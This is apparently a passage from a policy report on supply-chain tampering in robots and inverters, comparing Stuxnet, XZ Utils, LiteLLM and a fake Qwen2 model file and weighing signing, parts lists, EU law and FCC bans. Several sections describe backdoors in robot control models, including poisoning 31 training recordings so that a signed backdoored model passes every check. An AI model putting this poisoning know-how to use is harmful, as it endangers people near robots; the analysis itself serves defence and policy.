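In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, which connect solar panels or batteries to the electricity grid. One of the story's two unnamed sources also described cellular radios in batteries from several suppliers. The full story, carried by TechCentral, named no manufacturers and gave no numbers. If the sources were right, an intruder could use such a radio to bypass the owner's firewall, which only controls traffic on the owner's network.

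Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo". The US Department of Energy later shared its analysis with the industry. Its laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the official documentation, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). The department judged both differences unintentional and harmless, explaining that documentation often lists only the communication features that are switched on.

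Thirty inverters are too few to rule out malicious devices. Even if the laboratories chose them at random, finding no malicious device would be consistent with a true rate of up to 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. It is also unclear whether the sample included any of the devices that Reuters's sources described.

Both accounts say that some inverters could communicate in ways their documents omitted. They disagree mainly about how serious this was and whether it was intentional, as in the dispute over the Go1's remote-access service. DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. The US communications regulator restricted foreign inverters and robots in July 2026. The reasons quoted in FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) describe possible harm but do not mention the discovery of any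 compromised device.

### What gave the tampering away

The table uses the fake Qwen2 file as its example of a malicious model file. Nobody has established that the inverters were tampered with.

| Case | Layer altered | Point of entry | Time to discovery | What revealed it | Part played by detection methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Industrial controller code | Removable drives and flaws in Windows | About a year | A computer that kept restarting | An antivirus specialist identified it after the symptom appeared |
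| Pagers | Battery | Assembly, before delivery | At least seven months | The attackers set them off | Scanners found nothing |
| XZ Utils | System software | Official release files | About five weeks | Slow logins and memory warnings | A general tool for finding bugs gave one of the clues |
| LiteLLM | Software package | Stolen publishing credentials | 1 hour 19 minutes | A crashed computer | None in the first discovery; user reports sped up the removal |
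| Fake Qwen2 model | Code in a model file | Public upload | Three days | A security researcher's report | The site's own scanners had not flagged it |
| Inverters | Possibly communication hardware | Unknown | Unknown | Experts took equipment apart | Inspection found the undocumented features but not their purpose |

The Stuxnet, XZ Utils and LiteLLM attacks all came to light through presumably unintended side effects. In each case, someone with the skill to investigate noticed a computer behaving oddly. Specialists used technical tools to find the cause, but tools built to detect tampering did not discover any of the three attacks.

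A backdoor in a control model's weights is much less likely to be discovered through a crash or slowdown of the robot, because it adds no separate program that could cause one.

The discovery times in the table are probably shorter than those for tampering in general, because a case enters the record only once someone discovers it. An alteration that goes unnoticed for 15 years is missing from the record until then, and some are never found. Averaging the recorded times would therefore give an owner false reassurance.

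Systematic searches give better evidence of how common tampering is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a search of 98,380 public "skills" (add-ons for AI agents). The researchers confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630. This is a minimum, because they closely examined only the add-ons flagged by an automated screen. A similar search for backdoors in robot control models would need a detector that works reliably on many kinds of backdoor, and nobody has built one yet.

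### No confirmed case of a backdoored robot model

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately putting a backdoor in the control model of a robot in use. VicOne describes an imagined scenario in which a fleet of 50 warehouse robots ignore obstacles when they see a yellow floor marker. The working attacks on vision-language-action (VLA) models come from researchers' experiments.

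The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that no backdoored robots exist, because a successful backdoor leaves no public record. Even after someone uses one, the resulting accident may appear to have been caused by a worn part or an ordinary model error. Few owners can examine the model's weights, and a company that did find a backdoor might keep quiet to protect its reputation.

Suppose ten manufacturers had shipped backdoored control models and each case had a 5% chance of becoming public by now. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Someone who initially thought ten cases and no cases equally likely should then lower the probability of ten cases only from 50% to about 37%. If each case had a 50% chance of becoming public, hearing about none should lower it to about 0.1%. The lack of known cases will be stronger evidence against backdoors once independent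 examiners routinely check control models with methods that work.

Real cases might also be rare because VLA models are new and few robots in daily use depend on them. An attacker can also often control a robot through a shared password or an unprotected Bluetooth connection, which takes less effort than poisoning its training data and waiting for the manufacturer to release the model.

### Which lessons apply to robots

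The pagers show that altered hardware can pass an ordinary security inspection, and explosives would be even easier to hide in a robot. Six grams of explosive took up a significant part of a pager's battery, but would be only 0.3% of the weight of a two-kilogram robot battery. Measuring the battery's capacity would not reveal the explosive, because ordinary batteries vary by more than that. An attacker could also injure someone without explosives by altering a motor controller, since a robot arm can move with enough force to do so.

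Stuxnet is the closest parallel to an attack on a robot's motors. At Natanz, nuclear inspectors provided evidence that didn't pass through the corrupted controller. An outside camera or power meter could do the same for a robot, and much faster, because it would measure each movement and nobody would have to wait for machines to wear out.

XZ Utils and LiteLLM both had release files that didn't match the public source code. A robot maker can check for this in the open-source packages it uses, although some differences are harmless because developers often add automatically generated files to a release. After the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers compared the packages published between versions 1.78.0 and 1.82.6 with their source code. An owner can't check a control model in the same way, because its weights come from a long training process that outsiders usually can't repeat and even the developer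 may not be able to reproduce them exactly.

Waiting before installing an update can also help. PyPI recommends that developers set their software to ignore packages less than about three days old, except for urgent security fixes. A three-day delay would have avoided the altered LiteLLM and Telnyx packages, but not XZ Utils or Stuxnet. The delay works only if other people install the update first and notice a problem, so it wouldn't help if every robot owner waited or if the backdoor stayed dormant for those three days.

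In the software cases, it helped most that many independent users could examine the same code. LiteLLM has 15 to 20 million installations a week, and 13 people reported the malicious versions to PyPI. Freund could compare XZ Utils with an earlier version, read its source code and trace its execution step by step. An owner of a closed robot may notice the same half-second delay but have no earlier version for comparison and no way to read the firmware. There may also be only a few hundred other owners, all with the same limited access.

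Manufacturers could recover part of this advantage by publishing fingerprints of each release and giving outside researchers access to the firmware and weights. Owners could then confirm that they all had the same files, and a discovery on one robot would apply to the rest. Having more examiners would make an ordinary malicious program easier to find, but it would help less with a backdoor in the weights, because even thousands of examiners may not know what to look for among billions of numbers.

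## Supply-chain records, product rules and import bans

When nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it has a backdoor, an owner can still ask for records of who made the model, what they made it from and who has handled it since. These records can show that a part is not the one the supplier sent and narrow down who had the chance to tamper with it, but they don't show what the model will do. European Union law will require some of these records. The US government has instead barred most new models of foreign-made mobile robots from its market.

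### One robot, three suppliers

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot relies on three suppliers. One publishes a base VLA model, another sells 10,000 recordings of people steering robots through warehouse tasks, and the third makes motor controllers with firmware already installed. The robot maker trains the base model further on the recordings and installs the result. Four kinds of record could document this supply chain.

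A software parts list, usually called a software bill of materials (SBOM), names the programs in a product. According to TechInformed, draft rules from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) define it as a formal record of a device's software and firmware components and their supply-chain relationships. A useful entry gives the component's name, version, supplier and fingerprint. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the physical parts. When the altered versions of LiteLLM were discovered, a robot maker with complete SBOMs could have searched the lists for those version numbers instead of examining every robot.

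A parts list for an AI system also includes the base model, datasets, training program and training settings that shape the trained model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software parts lists, have fields for models and datasets.

A parts list can be wrong because the person who wrote it made a mistake or lied. A build record is harder to falsify because the build system produces it and signs it with a key that the developers can't reach. For the warehouse robot, the record would list the fingerprints of the base weights, the recordings, the training program and the finished weights. Such a record might have exposed the XZ Utils attack, in which the release files contained a line missing from the public source code.

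In model signing, the publisher signs the fingerprints of all the files in a model, so a customer can check the whole model before loading it. The practice is new, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool only in April 2025.

The table shows which record could reveal each of seven changes to the robot.

| Change | Record that could reveal it | What the check would show |
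|---|---|---|
| A stranger uploads a backdoored copy of the base model under a similar name | Model signature | No valid signature from the real publisher |
| The robot maker uses a different base model from the one it promised | Build record | The fingerprint of another model |
| Someone alters the recordings on their way to the robot maker | AI parts list and build record | Fingerprints that differ from the data supplier's |
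| The controller supplier switches to another firm's firmware | Software parts list | Firmware that is not on the list |
| An intruder replaces the finished weights | Model signature | An invalid signature |
| A repair shop fits a counterfeit controller that runs a copy of the genuine firmware | None, unless each controller can prove its identity | Nothing unusual |
| The data supplier poisons the recordings before computing their fingerprints | None | Nothing unusual |

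The fourth row assumes that the owner can measure the controller's firmware reliably, which is difficult if the controller lacks protected hardware.

### How a signed backdoor passes every check

The last row describes a signed backdoor. An employee of the data supplier alters 31 of the 10,000 recordings, the same share as in the DropVLA experiments. The supplier then computes the fingerprint of the altered set. The robot maker trains on exactly that set and correctly lists it in the build record. The maker signs the weights, the robot accepts the signature at start-up, and attestation confirms that the robot is running the signed weights.

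Every statement in this chain is true, but the tampering came before the first signature. Repeating the training on the same recordings wouldn't help either, because it would produce another backdoored model.

The records become much more useful once somebody discovers the backdoor. The robot maker can trace which models it trained on those recordings and which robots run them, and the supplier's other customers can do the same. Without records, they would have to suspect every model they own. An investigator could also look up who made the 31 recordings and when. That kind of evidence is needed to tell a planted trigger from an accidental shortcut such as the yellow mat.

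### False records and missing ones

A company can mislead a regulator about where its product was made. In July 2026, the FCC ordered Odyssey Robot, a drone company, to explain why it should keep its authorisations to sell, alleging that it had falsely described its drones as made in the United States. The FCC learned of the problem only because Odyssey had named a US assembler, which the rules didn't require it to do. The assembler says it never assembled the drones.

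The other case involved doorbell cameras from a company called Eken. Researchers published security flaws in the cameras in February 2024. Converge Beauty, a company with no earlier FCC records, then obtained new identification numbers for electrically identical cameras, using an application signed by Eken employees. A customer who avoided the Eken name could still have bought the same camera, and the FCC acknowledges that it can't quickly find identical products sold under other brands. A robot with known flaws could reach owners under a new brand name in the same way.

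In July 2026, the FCC proposed requiring a signed hardware and software parts list with every application to certify a device. The list would state who made each component, where they made it and what share of the total component value came from each country. Companies would have 30 days to report changes. The FCC puts the cost at under $5,000 for each existing program and up to $10,000 for each piece of hardware. The comment period closed in September, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

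The FCC's rough estimate is that about half of the equipment of all kinds submitted for authorisation already meets the proposed requirements, and the agency has asked companies for better figures. There appears to be no comparable figure for robot makers. The robots that researchers have taken apart are not encouraging. One exoskeleton maker protects its firmware with only a checksum, so it is unlikely to keep signed build records. The proposal covers hardware, software and firmware but doesn't mention training data, so a company could comply fully without recording where its model's training examples came from.

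### What European law will require

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), as corrected, applies from 20 January 2027. Its safety requirements include a section on "protection against corruption", whether accidental or intentional. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in its software, its configuration, or hardware that gives access to safety-critical software.

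Both an authorised update and an intruder's change to the warehouse robot's firmware should therefore leave a record. A separate provision requires a log of interventions and of new safety software versions to remain available for five years after each upload, so that the manufacturer can prove compliance if a national authority asks. That provision does not give the robot's owner a right to see the log.

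The regulation sets out what the evidence must cover but not how to protect it. A log kept only on the robot might satisfy the regulation, even though an intruder could rewrite it. The regulation also leaves unclear how far the duty to protect safety-critical software extends to a VLA model. If a separate controller limits the robot's speed near people, the manufacturer could argue that safety doesn't depend on the model's weights. That argument would be weak for a robot that could hand someone the wrong chemical while moving at a safe speed. The duty to record changes is broader, because it covers software in general.

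Robot vacuums and most other household appliances fall outside the Machinery Regulation, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers nearly all products that can connect to a network or another device. The Act's requirements take effect in stages.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including for products already on sale |
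| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including protection against corruption |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, including secure design, parts lists and updates |

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The duty depends on reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. A demonstration by researchers on their own robots, such as UniPwn, would not trigger it, although from December 2027 the manufacturer would still have to fix the flaw without delay.

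From that date, manufacturers must also provide free security updates for at least five years, unless they expect people to use the product for less time. They must draw up a software parts list that covers at least the product's direct dependencies, which are the packages it uses itself. The list can leave out the packages that those packages use, and manufacturers don't have to publish it. An owner who wants to check a robot against its parts list may therefore need to ask for the list in the purchase contract.

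The Cyber Resilience Act also requires products to protect their programs, commands and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and to report corruption. This standard fits the secret support channel well because it depends on the user's authorisation, not the manufacturer's. But most manufacturers will assess their own compliance, and neither law prescribes a test for backdoors in weights. A manufacturer that unknowingly signed the poisoned model could meet all of these record-keeping duties.

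### The US listing of foreign-made robots

The FCC authorises most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them in the United States. Under a 2019 law, it keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security authorities have judged an unacceptable risk, and it can't authorise new models of anything on the list. At first the list mainly named companies, such as Huawei. In December 2025, the FCC added foreign-made drones as a category, and in March 2026 it added consumer routers. On 28 July 2026, it added foreign-produced power inverters and "advanced robotic devices".

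Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that

- moves on the ground and works at a distance from its operator, using commands, sensor data or both
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station
- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings
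- has a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second
- depends on software, which can include AI model weights, for its navigation, perception, data collection or remote control.

The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, so the rule still applies if the control model runs on a cloud server. The definition excludes road vehicles, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, many medical devices and fixed industrial robots. The warehouse robot meets the definition because it has wheels, but the same arm bolted to the floor would be excluded, even with the same backdoored model.

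The speed threshold is also a poor guide to the risk of tampering. Data that researchers captured from a Unitree G1 averaged about 2.5 kilobits a second, so a connection far slower than 200 kilobits a second could carry information about a robot's surroundings or a command that activates a backdoor.

A robot is "foreign-produced" if it fails the test for domestic goods in federal purchasing rules. To pass, the robot has to be made in the United States, and US components have to account for more than 65% of its total component cost. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), citing the purchasing regulation, puts the threshold at 75% from 2029. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives 70%, which appears to be a mistake. Parts from allied countries count as foreign, but it doesn't matter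 where engineers designed the robot.

Lawyers also read the cost test differently for mass-market robots. Morgan Lewis notes that federal purchasing rules generally waive it for off-the-shelf goods made in the United States. K&L Gates, relying on the FCC's published answers, describes the 65% share as a condition for every robot.

### The stated reasons

The FCC acted on a determination by a group of government agencies convened by the White House. According to the FCC (2026) notice, the two main risks are that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the US economy and national security, and that weak cybersecurity could endanger critical infrastructure and people. The determination adds that hostile actors could use the robots' data to watch Americans or take control of the robots remotely.

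According to K&L Gates, the determination cites three incidents as evidence: the flaw that gave access to thousands of household robots, the UniPwn weaknesses in Unitree robots, and a report of a possible pre-installed backdoor in four-legged robots, which matches the Go1 case. These incidents support the claim that some foreign robots have had poor security. They are much weaker evidence of deliberate tampering, which nobody has established in any of the three cases. Researchers found all three problems by examining robots, so the incidents don't show that inspection is hopeless. The undetectability proofs and the failures of backdoor detectors on large models are better evidence for that.

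### Robots already approved

The listing applies only to new models. According to the FCC (2026) fact sheet, companies can still import and sell models the agency has already approved, owners can keep using their robots, and the listing doesn't affect federal government purchases. Other procurement rules may restrict those purchases.

The FCC issued a waiver for approved robots on the day of the listing. Until at least 1 January 2029, they can receive software and firmware updates that protect consumers from harm or keep the robots working. Sidley explains that without the waiver, approved robots could not have received even a security patch, because a rule change in December 2025 had barred minor modifications to listed equipment. The FCC had already issued similar waivers for drones and routers.

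Blocking updates would leave known flaws open on every robot in use, but the waiver that allows them also preserves the easiest way for a dishonest maker to install a backdoor. The agencies judged foreign production too risky for new models, yet the same makers still write the software for the old ones. For at least the next two years, owners of approved robots will have no more protection against a malicious update than they had before.

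Hardware changes need a separate waiver. The FCC granted the first such waiver for a robot in October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that it went to Intel for foreign-made factory robots.

### Conditional approvals

A manufacturer can ask the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to exempt a robot or a class of robots. It has to apply by 1 January 2028. Morgan Lewis describes three groups of required information:

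- who owns and runs the company, including every owner of at least 5% and any foreign government influence
- a detailed parts list, with the origin of each component, the design and the onboard software, and the company responsible for updates
- a schedule for moving production to the United States, with planned spending and hiring, and quarterly progress reports.

The second group would help an investigator trace a tampered part. The application doesn't require a security test of the robot or an examination of its weights, though the department can request more information. K&L Gates interprets the process as focusing more on commitments to manufacture in the United States than on a technical audit.

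The department exempted drones on its Blue UAS list, citing "rigorous security testing", according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Sidley notes that no similar list exists for ground robots.

The first robots approved were four models from the Swedish company Husqvarna, named in an FCC (2026) notice of 9 September. Davis (2026), in *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company*, writes that virtually no robots had met the requirements without an exemption. Schock (2026), relying on another website's account, reports in *US-Saugroboter-Bann* that 13 robot makers had exemptions by the end of October. Only one of them, the US start-up Matic, sold robot vacuums.

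### The case for controlling the source

Supporters of exclusion have a serious argument that if an examiner can't find a well-made backdoor, the only remaining protection is to choose suppliers unlikely to plant one. The exploding pagers are the best example, because a buyer who controlled the assembly line could have kept out the explosives that scanners missed.

The argument is strongest when a hostile government has power over the manufacturer. Unlike a rogue employee, who has to hide an alteration from colleagues, the government could order the whole company to cooperate and send a malicious update to every robot at once. An owner who waited for evidence of tampering would then get it too late.

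Supporters also want the restrictions to cover more of the components inside products. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the FCC that thousands of approved devices contain components from companies on the Covered List. FDD (2026) calls this a critical threat and urges more comprehensive rules. Since 13 October, the FCC has refused to authorise products with certain "logic-bearing" components, such as processors, from named companies. *Covered List Roundup* reports that the agency has blocked two products containing chips from a Huawei subsidiary. It also reports that no central list names every company whose parts trigger the ban.

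This evidence concerns particular companies, as does the filing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Protecting against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), which defends the drone listing by citing two Chinese makers, DJI and Autel. The filing doesn't explain why a Swedish robot lawnmower should need an exemption. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* observes that the robot listing treats all countries alike on its face but is widely understood to target China.

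### The case against

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, argues that the rules should "target identifiable threats" instead of restricting whole categories. CCIA (2026) estimates that the FCC's Covered List actions of 2026, which include routers, inverters and robots, could cost $5.3 billion over five years. Its policy site, Project DISCO, adds that equipment made in a closely allied country does not raise the same security concerns. The estimate calls for caution because the association's members would bear some of these costs, but the argument about allies doesn't depend on the estimate.

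Place of production can be assessed like any other detector. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 robot models are foreign-made, and that someone has tampered with 1% of the foreign models and 0.2% of the domestic ones. Excluding all foreign models would remove, on average, 8 of the 8.4 tampered models, a detection rate of 95%. It would also remove 792 of about 992 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 80%. If tampering were equally common in foreign and domestic models, both rates would be 80%, and origin would not help identify tampered robots. Nobody has measured either rate of tampering. A government might still accept so many false alarms if one successful attack would be disastrous and domestic robots could replace the excluded ones.

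A robot can also pass the cost test with many foreign parts. Suppose a US factory spends $10,000 on a robot's components, $6,600 of it with US makers of the frame, battery and arm. The robot counts as domestic until 2029, even if the other $3,400 buys a foreign main computer and motor controllers, the parts an attacker would most want to alter. If the US share were $6,400, the robot would count as foreign-produced, even if its only imported parts were wheels and sheet metal.

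The control model can fall entirely outside the test. Sidley notes that the definition of a robot mentions model weights, but that whether a robot is covered depends entirely on its hardware. A US manufacturer could download a base model from abroad, train it on recordings from a third country and sell the robot without an exemption. A free download would not change the cost calculation.

Domestic production doesn't remove the risk of insider tampering. The malicious releases of XZ Utils probably involved a developer the project trusted, and any company that trains control models has staff who could alter the training data.

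Some official decisions make the policy look as much like economic protection as security. In August, the Department of War exempted foreign-produced inverters that qualify for a US tax credit for domestic production. Its reasoning, as quoted by the FCC, was that Congress and the president had treated such inverters as domestically produced, so they don't pose the security risks identified in July. But eligibility for the tax credit doesn't show whether an inverter contains a hidden radio. In *Tip of the Spear* (2026), Goel, Inman and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight describe the Covered List as a tool of "security-driven industrial policy", though they mean this more as a description than a complaint. China accused the United States of protectionism, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

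### Control over changes as an alternative test

Two companies that make communication modules have suggested that the FCC use criteria closer to the actual risk when deciding who "produced" a device. Eagle Electronics, a US company, proposed that a foreign original design shouldn't count against a product if a US company exclusively controls its current design and the compiling, signing and delivery of its firmware. The product would also have to block every other update route and undergo an independent security evaluation. Telit Cinterion proposed treating anyone who signs a device's firmware, runs its update system or holds its keys as one of its producers. The FCC has asked for comments on both ideas.

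Either criterion would identify who can change a robot after its sale, which matters more for tampering than where it was assembled. Eagle's would also let a foreign design qualify on evidence about its security. But both concern firmware and updates, so neither would cover the employee who altered 31 recordings before anything was signed. Regulators writing a rule for that risk would also have to ask who trained the control model, on whose data, and whether an independent examiner could see the records.
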